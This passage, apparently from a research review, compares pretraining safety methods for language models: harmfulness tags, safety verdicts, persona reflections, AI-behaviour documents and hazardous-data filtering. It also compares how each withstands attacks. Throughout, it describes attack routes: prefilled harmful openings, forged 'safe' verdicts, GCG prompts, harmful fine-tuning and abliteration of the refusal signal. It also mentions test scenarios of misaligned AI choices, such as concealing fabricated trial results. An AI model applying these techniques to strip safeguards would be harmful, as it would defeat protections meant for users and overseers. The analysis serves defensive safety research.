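Work on red-flag and refusal tokens showed that developers can teach a model a label after pretraining. Maini and colleagues tested whether teaching it that late is good enough. They compared a model that saw harmfulness tags in pretraining with one that had standard pretraining and saw the tags only in instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time on the first model and about 30% on the second. The researchers conclude that the tag has to be present from pretraining.

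However, the two models differ in more than the timing of the tags. The figure of about 8% matches the full recipe, which also includes the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The other model had standard pretraining, which includes none of these. Under ordinary decoding, those data changes alone lowered the rate by 15.8 points, from 38.8% to 23.0%, so they could account for most of the 22-point gap between early and late tags.

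A rough calculation suggests that they do not account for all of it. Each tagged model can be compared with an untagged model that had the same pretraining data in other respects:

| Pretraining data | Without tags | With tags | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (tags only in instruction tuning) | 38.8% | about 30% | about 23% |
| Rewritten text, refusals and moral education (tags from pretraining) | 23.0% | about 8% | about 64% |

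Early tags, together with SafeBeam, removed a much larger share of the remaining harmful replies. The calculation assumes that the 23.0% comes from an untagged model and that the late-tagged model also used SafeBeam, which the researchers do not specify. If that model used ordinary decoding, the gap could be due to the different decoders. The calculation also assumes that tags would have worked as well with raw data as with rewritten data. They might not, because SafeBeam can only choose among continuations to which the model already assigns high probability, and more of these are safe in a model trained on refusals and gentle explanations.

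Even if the early tags themselves caused the better result, the reason could be the amount of tagged text rather than the timing. The early-tagged model was trained on tags throughout the unsafe portion of a 600-billion-token corpus, while the late-tagged model was trained on them only in a much smaller post-training set. Korbak and colleagues' comparison of early and late labels had the same weakness. A late-tagged model with the same rewritten pretraining data, the same decoder and far more tagged text would come closer to isolating the effect of timing.

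The late tags still helped somewhat, since 30% is below the standard model's 38.8%. Unlike Xhonneux and colleagues with their red-flag module, Maini and colleagues did not try to restore the late tags after fine-tuning.

### Starting the interventions later

Sam and colleagues kept the architecture, the datasets and the 600-billion-token budget the same, but started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, the models trained only on safe text. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout, without the interventions. They ran the series once with tags and once with only the rewritten text and refusals. For ordinary decoding, they drew each token from the ten most likely and averaged over five samples. For SafeBeam, they used ten beams.

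The best starting point depended on the decoder and on the attack:

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No noticeable difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues summarise their results as favouring early interventions, and their results for SafeBeam after fine-tuning fit that summary. With ordinary decoding, however, a model did better if it trained on 120 billion tokens of safe text before the interventions began, and before fine-tuning, a start as late as 360 billion tokens was also among the best. The researchers suggest that a model may form more durable habits if it learns general knowledge before it trains on safety data. The three models that received the interventions all ended pretraining on the same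 kind of data, so what they saw last cannot explain the differences between them.

The GCG results conflict with the fine-tuning results. With SafeBeam, the models that started seeing tags at 20% or 60% of training resisted the optimised prompts significantly better than the model that had seen tags from the beginning, a result the researchers call surprising. Without SafeBeam, timing made no noticeable difference, possibly because the attack targets the first word of the reply, which post-training largely controls, and all the models had the same post-training. The attack optimised prompts only to make the model agree. An attack that also tried to keep the tag's probability low would be a more demanding test of SafeBeam, because the decoder depends entirely on that probability.

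Models that started on the modified data earlier also saw more of it. Those that started 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through training saw 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens of it. This is most troublesome for the SafeBeam result after fine-tuning, which is the most important finding about labels. The best model there had also seen the most tags, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether it did best because it saw them early or because it saw more of them. Under GCG, the model that had seen the most tags did worse than models that had seen fewer, so the number of tags cannot explain that result.

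This design also leaves out models that first learn bad text without labels and then have to unlearn it. The argument for early labels is mainly about such models. Korbak and colleagues' late starters fit that description, but Sam and colleagues' late starters had trained on safe text, so they had little to unlearn. A late start may have worked well for them because their earlier data was already filtered. A developer who has trained on raw web text and wants to add tags for the last 40% of training can't rely on these results.

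Chance could account for some of the pattern. The error ranges for ordinary decoding show how much results varied between samples from the same model, not between separately trained models. SafeBeam always gives the same output, so its results have no error range. The researchers did not repeat the pretraining runs because each took 32 high-end processors six or seven days, so a difference between two starting points might shrink or reverse in a second run.

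### What the models represent internally

Sam and colleagues also looked for signs of the tags inside the models, using linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They took the activations at the last token of each text and trained the probes on 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen unsafe text above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

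Models that received the interventions earlier separated the two kinds of text more cleanly. This effect was slight without tags and larger with them, and tagging from the beginning gave the highest AUC. The trend was similar in the first and middle layers, but the separation was clearest in the last layer.

In the last layer, this result is close to a direct consequence of the training. Language models compute each token's raw score as a weighted sum of the final activations $h$, so for the tag

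$$z_{\text{tag}}=w_{\text{tag}}\cdot h ,$$

and a linear probe computes a score of the same form, $w\cdot h+b$. A model that has learned to predict tags in unsafe text must already have arranged its final activations so that a weighted sum picks out unsafe text. The probe finds that arrangement again. Its safe and unsafe labels also came from GPT-4o-mini's rubric, which had trained one of the scorers behind the tags. The probe is therefore good evidence that the model learned the tag, and the trend in the earlier layers suggests that the distinction is not confined to the output.

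The model trained with tags from the beginning had the cleanest internal separation between harmful and harmless text, but under ordinary decoding the safest base models were those that started tags later. A model can therefore recognise harmful text without avoiding it. The separation seems to help only when the decoding method uses it, as SafeBeam does and ordinary sampling doesn't. The probe's AUC before and after fine-tuning would be a more useful measure of durability. If it stayed high while attack success rose, fine-tuning would have left the model's knowledge of harm intact and changed only what the model does with it.

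### The cost in helpfulness and ability

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing everything, so both studies also tested harmless requests. Maini and colleagues used 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects and found that safety pretraining did not increase refusals compared with standard pretraining. They did not include SafeBeam in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether reaching the 8.3% result made the model less helpful. Elsewhere in the preprint, they mention a modest downside from over-refusal.

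Sam and colleagues tested SafeBeam on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Models with earlier interventions complied slightly more often under ordinary decoding but refused slightly more often under SafeBeam, although their compliant replies under SafeBeam were more helpful. The researchers also counted replies in which the model produced the tag, at which point a service could stop and substitute a standard refusal. So the setting that held up best after fine-tuning, tags from the start plus SafeBeam, is also the one where over-refusal rose.

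The judge may also slightly overstate SafeBeam's benefit. HarmBench's instructions tell the judge not to count vague or very short harmful replies, and SafeBeam could produce more of these because it discards half of its options at every word. Some of the fall from 23.0% to 8.3% might therefore reflect weaker writing. Measuring the coherence of SafeBeam's replies would show whether it does.

On nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the average score was 42.8% for the model trained on raw data and 42.9% for the one trained with rewritten text, refusals and moral education. The largest drop was from 7.0% to 4.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Maini and colleagues list no scores for a tagged model or for SafeBeam, so their evidence for no loss in ability covers only the data changes. A model this small, which solves about one in twenty of the GSM8K problems, can give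 little practical help with most dangerous requests even when it complies.

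## Safety verdicts between passages, tested against stronger attacks

Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University fine-tuned their own models and SafeLM on harmful data, and also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. The Carnegie Mellon studies tried neither attack. The Tsinghua model, which learned safety verdicts through their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, resisted prefilling and GCG attacks far better than a standard model or SafeLM. It also resisted fine-tuning on harmful data, but only while the provider took measures that are impossible once the weights are public.

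### Training a model to judge its own text

The main model has 1.7 billion parameters, like SafeLM, and was trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The paper's other models range from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. A verdict followed every passage, so the main model's pretraining included hundreds of millions of verdicts. Most were presumably "safe", because FineWeb-Edu had already been filtered.

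The verdicts came from Qwen3Guard-Gen, a safety classifier with 600 million parameters. On a set of public benchmarks, it caught 91.3% of unsafe replies and passed 96.4% of safe ones. For user requests, it caught 98.2% of the unsafe ones but passed only 62.6% of the harmless ones. In post-training, every reply opens with a verdict on the user's request, so a model that copied the classifier perfectly would treat many harmless requests as unsafe, at least among the sensitive ones these benchmarks favour.

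The standard model was trained on the same text in both stages, but without verdicts. Its post-training included refusals and "safety recovery" examples, in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Those examples are meant to make safety training affect more than the first few words of a reply, so this baseline should be somewhat stronger than a model with ordinary safety training.

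### Attacks through the prompt

All three models refused nearly every plain harmful request. For the prefilling attack, Li and colleagues took 330 harmful requests and started each reply with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. They ran GCG on two other sets of requests, DirectHarm4 and AdvBench. The table uses results from the first version of the paper and gives the share of replies that a language model judged to be helping with the request. It includes two partial versions of the method.

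| Model | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.2% | 19.1% | 44.0% |
| SafeLM | 60.9% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| Verdicts in pretraining only | 57.6% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| Verdicts in post-training only | 18.2% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Verdicts in both | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

An appendix to the current version lists rates of 64.2%, 21.2% and 35.7% for the standard model on the same attacks, and repeats the SafeLM figures. The verdict model again has the lowest rates.

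The theory of shallow safety training predicts the prefilling result. In two examples that Li and colleagues published, the model wrote a sentence or so of a harmful answer, judged it unsafe and stopped.

Verdicts in post-training alone provided most of this protection, lowering the prefilling rate by 47 points, compared with 59 for the full method. Also adding them to pretraining cut the remaining rate by about two-thirds, from 18.2% to 6.4%, but made no real difference on DirectHarm4.

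Training on verdicts only in pretraining gave almost no protection against prefilling and seems to have made GCG attacks easier. The model presumably no longer gave verdicts after post-training without them, so nothing stopped its replies. Li and colleagues conclude that training on verdicts has to continue through post-training.

The choice of measure also matters for models this small. Under prefilling, SafeLM failed to refuse 95.8% of the time but gave a harmful answer only 60.9% of the time. The remaining replies, about 35% of the total, were neither refusals nor harmful answers and were presumably incoherent or off topic.

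The judging in the first version favoured the verdict model in one respect. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained no refusal phrase and no unsafe verdict, and the language model judge also rated it harmful. A reply that gave 90 words of help and then an unsafe verdict therefore counted as a successful defence. Because passages could be up to 100 words long, a user could receive something useful before the model stopped. A service could prevent this by holding back each passage until its verdict arrived, but replies would be slower.

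More frequent verdicts also gave more protection against attacks on the input when Li and colleagues trained 360-million-parameter models with verdicts at most 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words apart.

The attacks on the 1.7-billion-parameter model were also not designed to account for verdicts. An attacker who knew about them would search for wording that produced both a "safe" verdict and compliance, or would write a false "safe" at the start of the reply. Li and colleagues tried the false verdict only in their synthetic medical world, where it worked better than an ordinary opening word.

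### Why SafeLM did worse than in its own tests

After adversarial fine-tuning, SafeLM gave harmful answers to more than 75% of requests without the SafeBeam decoder and more than 60% with it. Maini and colleagues had reported 23.0% without SafeBeam and 8.3% with it after fine-tuning.

The gap is mainly due to the fine-tuning data. Maini and colleagues used school arithmetic, while Li and colleagues used harmful requests with harmful answers. Fine-tuning on such harmful data would also weaken any tag that SafeBeam relies on.

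The data cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also fine-tuned SafeLM on arithmetic in the first version of their paper and measured a rate of 56.0%. They trained for five passes over the data, while Sam and colleagues, who belong to the team that built SafeLM, used one pass in their follow-up. The two groups also used different test requests and different judges. Li and colleagues told their judge to count any willingness to comply, as well as the vague or very short harmful replies that the HarmBench judge leaves out. Each of these differences would tend to raise Li and colleagues' rate, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

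In the same test, the standard model reached only 17.2%, so SafeLM did far worse. This reverses the ranking that Maini and colleagues found, but it does not refute their result. They gave their standard model nearly the same post-training as SafeLM, so the two differed mainly in pretraining. Li and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model that had different pretraining and different post-training, including the recovery examples. Their result is much better evidence about SafeLM as a finished model than about what its pretraining contributed.

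The SafeBeam result may not be evidence about harmfulness tags. Li and colleagues describe SafeLM's pretraining as filtering and rewriting. If they tested the public release, which was probably trained without tags, SafeBeam had no trained tag to use. The modest improvement with SafeBeam could then have come from the change of decoder, for instance if it made the harmful answers less coherent.

### What fine-tuning did to the verdicts

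In the current version of the paper, the provider controls the fine-tuning and mixes about 30 safety examples into the customer's data. It also alters the chat template (the fixed text that surrounds each message) so that the model must finish a verdict before answering. Only the verdict model received the altered template.

| Fine-tuning data | Verdict model with both measures | Verdict model with neither |
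|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful requests and answers | 7.00% | 79.50% |

With both measures in place, the model withstood an attack that took SafeLM above 75%, but with neither it did no better than SafeLM. The right-hand column is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

The first version of the paper separates the measures a little further. It used more training passes and different protections, so its figures are not exactly comparable with those above. One protection mixed in 200 randomly chosen examples from the model's own post-training data, and the other ran the classifier over the customer's data and inserted verdicts there.

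| Fine-tuning data | Standard | SafeLM | Verdict model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, unchanged | 17.2% | 56.0% | 41.4% |
| Arithmetic with 200 earlier examples | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic with verdicts inserted | 25.8% | 55.9% | 0.8% |
| Harmful data, unchanged | 83.7% | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Harmful data with 200 earlier examples | 71.1% | 76.1% | 68.3% |
| Harmful data with verdicts inserted | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

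After fine-tuning on arithmetic without verdicts, the verdict model was more than twice as unsafe as the standard one. This fits the gradient argument that text without verdicts trains a model not to give them. The verdict model probably relied on verdicts to refuse, so it lost its refusals along with the verdicts. Inserting verdicts into the arithmetic prevented nearly all of the damage, as expected from the same argument.

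In the row with 200 earlier examples, replay held the standard model at 0.5%, which leaves the verdict model almost nothing to improve on. This weakens the case for labels as a defence against accidental damage. The replayed examples made up only about 3% of the fine-tuning data, and the result suggests that Maini and colleagues' standard model would also have done much better with replay.

Replay did little against harmful data. All three models stayed near 70%, and the gap between the standard and verdict models was smaller than the error margin of about five points on each. The 7.00% in the current version must therefore depend heavily on the altered template, probably because harmful training examples teach the model to skip the verdict and the template prevents this. If the customer's examples never contain the opening of a verdict, training on them may also leave the model's ability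 to finish one mostly intact.

The zeros in the last row are not evidence of durability, because the standard model, which had never seen a verdict, got the same result. When the provider uses the classifier to label an attacker's data, the harmful requests and answers are marked as unsafe, so fine-tuning on that data is in effect safety training and teaches any model to reject such requests.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the habit is "not yet stable enough to survive finetuning in any format". They tried to make the verdicts harder to forget by adding a short hint about the next passage's content, so that the model would need the inserted text to predict what followed. The version with hints resisted attacks on the input very well, but its rate still rose from 0% to 33.5% after fine-tuning on arithmetic without verdicts.

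A provider with this much control could instead run the original classifier on every reply. Fine-tuning the main model would not change the classifier's weights, and with 600 million parameters the classifier needs fairly little compute. The verdict model's advantages are that it needs no second model and, perhaps, that its judgments draw on what it is about to write. Comparing it with a standard model guarded by Qwen3Guard-Gen would show how much these advantages matter.

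### Verdicts from pretraining against verdicts from post-training

The most direct evidence on whether early labels last longer comes from comparing two verdict models. One had verdicts in both its pretraining and post-training data, the other only in post-training. In the current version of the paper, the first recognised 91.22% of unsafe text and the second 80.35%. Both stayed safe after benign fine-tuning with the provider's measures. After adversarial fine-tuning, the model with verdicts in pretraining stayed safer.

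Part of that advantage could follow from recognition alone. Suppose a harmful answer runs to $m$ passages, and the model catches each one with probability $r$ and stops at the first it catches. If the catches are independent, the whole answer gets through with probability

$$(1-r)^m .$$

If catches were independent, the better model would miss one passage 8.8% of the time, both of two passages 0.8% of the time, and all of three 0.07% of the time. The other model's rates would be 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.8%. The ratio between the two models' miss rates would grow from about two to about eleven. In practice it should grow more slowly, because a model that misses one passage of an answer will often miss the next for the same reason.

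Better recognition came with more false alarms. The first version of the paper reports results on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. The model with verdicts in post-training alone wrongly flagged 6.9% of those requests, and the one with verdicts in both stages flagged 17.2%. But on everyday requests, a judge rated 96.0% of the full method's replies helpful, compared with 93.7% for the standard model. The two models' general knowledge scores were about the same (46.8% against 47.6%). The extra refusals are therefore likely to mainly affect people who ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

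The first version also reports results for the two models without help from the provider. After fine-tuning on unchanged arithmetic, the rate was 41.4% with verdicts in both stages and 60.1% with verdicts in post-training alone. The early verdicts made the avoidance last longer, by a margin well outside the reported error. But the standard model's rate was lower still, at 17.2%, so the early verdicts only reduced a weakness that the late ones had introduced. After fine-tuning on unchanged harmful data, the two models' rates were 80.5% and 85.0%, a difference too small to matter in practice.

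A less prominent result in the first version is better evidence that pretraining has a lasting effect. Li and colleagues took the model that had seen verdicts only in pretraining, and had then gone through full post-training without them, and fine-tuned it on arithmetic with verdicts inserted. Its attack success rate was 8.6%, compared with 20.0% after plain arithmetic. For the standard model, inserting verdicts raised the rate from 17.2% to 25.8%. Nearly every verdict on school arithmetic must be "safe", so this data could hardly have taught either model what "unsafe" means. The model pretrained with verdicts must have kept that knowledge and started using it again once the format returned.

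Together with the effect of the altered template, this suggests that the model's ability to judge text outlasts its habit of giving a verdict. Fine-tuning quickly removes the habit, no matter when the model learned it. The ability survives better if it comes from pretraining, but it gives no protection until something prompts the model to use it.

These comparisons isolate the pretraining verdicts better than the SafeLM experiments isolate tags, since the underlying text was the same in both stages. They don't separate the effect of seeing verdicts early from the effect of seeing many of them. Li and colleagues also kept only half of their post-training data, to avoid obscuring the effect of pretraining. That is sensible for detecting an effect, but it puts the model that gets all its verdicts in post-training at a disadvantage. A developer with a much larger post-training set might find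 a smaller gap. The team estimates that labelling 100 billion tokens of pretraining text takes about 3,200 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor, with a pipeline that produces both verdicts and hints.

### A synthetic medical world

With real web text, researchers can't easily tell whether a model learned a harmful answer from a page that the filter missed or inferred it from harmless pages. Li and colleagues built MedSafetyWorld to remove this doubt. It contains invented drugs and health outcomes, and a random graph determines which drug, or pair of drugs, causes which outcome. Templates turn each link into many sentences of ordinary-looking medical text.

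Text can run forward, from a drug to its effect, or in reverse, from an effect to a drug that causes it, and the effect can be safe or unsafe. Only reverse text with an unsafe effect counts as harmful. "Drug B leads to heart failure" warns of a side effect, while "heart failure can be caused by drug B" answers someone who wants to cause heart failure. Both sentences state the same fact, so the harm depends on which question the text answers.

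The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens under five settings. The baseline kept all four kinds of text. The other four changed the data as follows:

| Setting | Change to the pretraining text | Prefilling | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Harmful reverse text removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filtering | All text about unsafe effects removed | Near zero | Near zero |
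| Rewriting | Harmful reverse text reworded as a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Verdicts | Same text as filtering, with verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

All the models learned to refuse direct harmful requests in post-training. The filtered model had never read a harmful answer, but it had read that drug B leads to heart failure and had seen many safe facts stated in both directions. It could therefore reverse the harmful fact, and a short prefilled opening was enough to make it do so. Rewriting did worse than filtering, probably because a warning that names both the effect and the drug still teaches the link in the harmful direction.

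Stronger filtering worked because it kept the model from learning which drugs were dangerous. This also made the model less useful, as its accuracy on harmless questions, including ones about side effects, was 53.9%, down from 73.5%. The verdict model scored 75.0%, so it retained this information but mostly didn't use it for harm.

Each prefilling figure is the higher of two results, one from opening the response with "the" and one from opening it with a forged "safe" verdict. Against the verdict model, the forged verdict succeeded 7.6% of the time and "the" 3.6%. Against a model with verdicts only in post-training, the forged verdict succeeded 44.2% of the time. In a harder version of the world, where drugs act through an intermediate bodily change, it succeeded 16.8% of the time with verdicts in both stages and 64.2% with verdicts only in post-training. Learning verdicts in pretraining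 evidently made the model less likely to accept a forged one, though it was still far from immune.

Fine-tuning gave a similar contrast. With earlier examples mixed into the harmless fine-tuning data, the rate was 2.2% for verdicts in both stages and 33.0% for verdicts in post-training alone. The 2.2% in the table therefore depends on the provider replaying earlier examples, as do the results for the larger model. Li and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the harder world because the results were too unstable.

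This invented world shows that a model can acquire a harmful ability even when every harmful example has been removed from its training data, and that a label can restrain an ability the model acquired by inference. It can't show how often real models infer dangerous answers from harmless text. The inference tested here, from "A causes B" to "B is caused by A", is about the simplest there is, and the training data demonstrated it thousands of times with safe effects. Working out a dangerous procedure from chemistry textbooks takes many steps that no template demonstrates.

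The world also suits labels unusually well. Every link is safe or unsafe by construction, so the labels can be free of error. The test questions also use the same kinds of template as the training text. A real classifier makes mistakes, and real attackers look for requests unlike anything in the training data. The large advantage of early verdicts here, 7.6% against 44.2% under the forged verdict, is therefore a better guide to what pretraining labels can do in favourable conditions than to how they would perform in models trained on the web.

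## Pretraining changes that use no good-or-bad labels

Developers can also change what a model learns about harm without marking any text as good or bad. They can insert comments on what a document describes, add stories about well-behaved AI systems, or delete dangerous material. If the effects of such a change last as well as those of labelling, the labels probably aren't what makes avoidance last. Some of these methods resemble labelling because they pair harmful text with written criticism of it. They can test whether avoidance needs a fixed tag or verdict, but not whether it needs some judgment of the bad text.

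### First-person reflections in pretraining documents

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) inserted short comments at random points in ordinary documents. A language model wrote the comments in the voice of an assistant with fixed values, following a written set of principles called a constitution. After the line about the bus driver, for example, a comment might read, "I wouldn't insult someone over a delay they may not have caused." A special token before each comment marks the change of speaker. The token is the same for harmful and harmless text, so it doesn't label the text as good or bad.

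The researchers scored documents with the SafeLM safety classifier, then added reflections to everything that scored 3 or higher and to an equal amount of harmless text, about 10% of documents in total. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training data. The five main models each had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One had no reflections, and one learned nothing from the harmful documents. Of the other three, one had reflections throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, and one in both. All received the same post-training.

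This design separates the effect of timing from the effect of amount, which the label experiments did not do. The model with reflections throughout training and the model with them only in midtraining were trained to predict exactly the same tokens. The match is imperfect because the midtraining model was also given the annotated documents a second time, as context for the reflections.

The timing of the reflections had opposite effects on two kinds of test. All three models trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the two trained without them, and adding the reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as adding them from the start. The researchers suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals that models learn in post-training.

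On moral dilemmas, reflections helped only when they were included from the start of pretraining. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug. The model trained with reflections throughout chose the riskier option about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model, which did no better than the standard one. In a smaller pair of models (1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion training tokens), the gap was about 4 points. The advantage of early training was therefore greater in the larger models, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

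Minder and colleagues scored the dilemmas by the probability the model assigned to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The results therefore show which option a model leans towards, but not what it would do in a longer task.

They also varied the reflections in the smaller models. Models trained with neutral summaries or third-person comments followed the constitution about as well as the standard model but were slightly harder to jailbreak, so some of the resistance to jailbreaks doesn't depend on the assistant's own judgment of the text. Another model learned the reflections but not the harmful documents they commented on, and it also followed the constitution about as well as the standard model. This supports keeping bad text in the training data, which labelling also does.

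### Values lasted longer than refusals

Minder and colleagues then trained each finished model on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Before this training, about 2% of harmful requests made directly, without a jailbreak, succeeded. Afterwards, between 20% and 60% succeeded, depending on the model, and reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. When they mixed 3,000 safety examples from post-training into the chemistry data, the rate returned to about 2% in every model, including the standard one. Li and colleagues found a similar result when they replayed earlier examples during fine-tuning on arithmetic. When further training is harmless, replay protects models more than any change to pretraining has, and it takes far less compute.

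The value scores also fell, but the models with early reflections kept their lead. After the chemistry training, the models could no longer answer this test with a single letter, so the researchers started each reply with "The best course of action is option".

Two other disturbances also harmed refusals more than values. One replaced the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The other, abliteration, removes the internal signal that a model uses to refuse, and requires access to the weights. Both broke refusals in every model, and the models with reflections lost the most refusals. Value scores barely changed with the new marker, and the early-reflection models kept their lead on values after abliteration. Abliteration targets refusals, so it isn't surprising that values survived it better. The larger loss of refusals in the models with reflections is more worrying. Minder and colleagues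 suggest that stronger alignment may give a model a sharper internal picture of harmful behaviour, which an attacker can exploit. Labels might carry the same risk, since they teach a model to separate good text from bad.

The lead on moral dilemmas also depended on post-training. It appeared only when the post-training replies contained reflections in the same style, not when they were ordinary replies to the same prompts. In a related test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the standard model never did. Safety verdicts followed much the same pattern, with post-training determining whether the model used the knowledge it had retained from pretraining.

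### Changing how pretraining text portrays AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI systems they read about. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on mostly the same text, about 550 billion tokens. They left the text unchanged for one model and removed most discussion of AI for another. For the other two, they added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

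The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had written thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations, and they wrote none for the rest. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Pretraining text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
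| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random choice would score 50%, so the first model had only a weak preference for the aligned option. The documents about good behaviour therefore did more to strengthen this preference than to correct a bad one.

The difference remained after post-training. When the post-trained models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

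The researchers next fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, in nearly 1.9 million conversations. All the models stayed near the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training, so the differences between them remained. Tice and colleagues saw no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe, which should have moved the first model back towards its higher pretraining rate.

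The models received a lot of further training, but it was unlikely to change them much because the material was familiar. They had already trained on the multiple-choice questions in midtraining, and the Python examples came from the same family of datasets as their post-training. The test shows that the models trained on good examples kept their initial advantage when the further training didn't work against it. It can't show that those examples made alignment harder to remove, since the models without them also held steady.

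The researchers fine-tuned all four models on separate datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned after training on any one of these datasets, and no pretraining version was consistently more resistant. The good examples had lowered misalignment from 34% to 9% in the earlier test, but they did not reliably protect against this fine-tuning.

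Tice and colleagues also tested adding the good examples in a short stage after midtraining, using about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the examples throughout. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' finding that late reflections did nothing for moral dilemmas. The difference may be due to the content of the added text. Tice and colleagues' documents described AI systems facing choices much like those in the test, while the reflections commented on ordinary web pages, so the model had to generalise much further from them. Starting early may matter more when the training text is less like the test.

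### Deleting hazardous knowledge

Reflections and stories leave a model's harmful knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring it by deleting biology text that could help someone develop a biological weapon, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. The strict filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, 8% to 9% of the total. A looser version used a classifier to keep harmless documents during the last 50 billion tokens.

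They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written questions about subjects close to biological weapons. The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge but are fairly harmless themselves. The main attack was fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about these subjects for 10,000 steps (weight updates). The attacks in the ten earlier studies they compared had stopped after 8 to 3,000 steps.

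The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards tested. Those safeguards were two forms of circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles soon made circuit breaking ineffective, but the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from the same articles.

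Deletion did not remove all of the knowledge. On multiple-choice questions chosen to be hard to guess, where chance is 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.6% and the loosely filtered model 33.9%. The loosely filtered model therefore kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance. Some of that remaining margin may come from skill at comparing options, because the filtered models scored no better than chance when they could not see the options side by side.

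An attacker could also supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. But no defence, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

The researchers also note that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing time. Building the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be even harder to assemble.

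Filters can also miss much of what they should remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so two-thirds of the margin over chance remained. Chen, Tucker and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy. They raise the main objection to labels, which is that conditional training still teaches harmful knowledge that a jailbreak might bring out.

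### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore than a habit

To help with a dangerous task, a model needs the relevant information and a tendency to give it out. Deletion is meant to remove the information, whereas labelling leaves it in place and is meant to change the tendency.

Suppose a task requires 1,000 separate facts, and each fine-tuning example can teach one. A model trained with labels already knows all of them. Ten examples of compliance may be enough to change its habit of refusing, as they were for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Qi and colleagues' experiments, and the attacker can then use all 1,000 facts. The same ten examples might make a filtered model equally willing, but they would teach it only ten facts. The attacker would have to find the other 990 and train the model on those too. Removing a habit therefore takes a small and roughly fixed number of examples, while the number needed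 to restore knowledge grows with how much is missing.

Real models need fewer examples than this because they can infer some facts from others. For example, the filtered model in Li and colleagues' synthetic medical world inferred harmful answers from harmless sentences. Deletion should work best when the knowledge is precise, rare and hard to infer.

Filtering should protect much less against behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as insults or a willingness to attempt whatever a user asks. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on raw data and one on data filtered for harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples, five times over. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the raw-data model, and it was much easier to break with prompts that contained several examples of compliance. Neither model had harmfulness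 tags, so the experiment doesn't test whether tags would have lasted. It may explain why filtering held up for 10,000 steps in one study and failed in the other.

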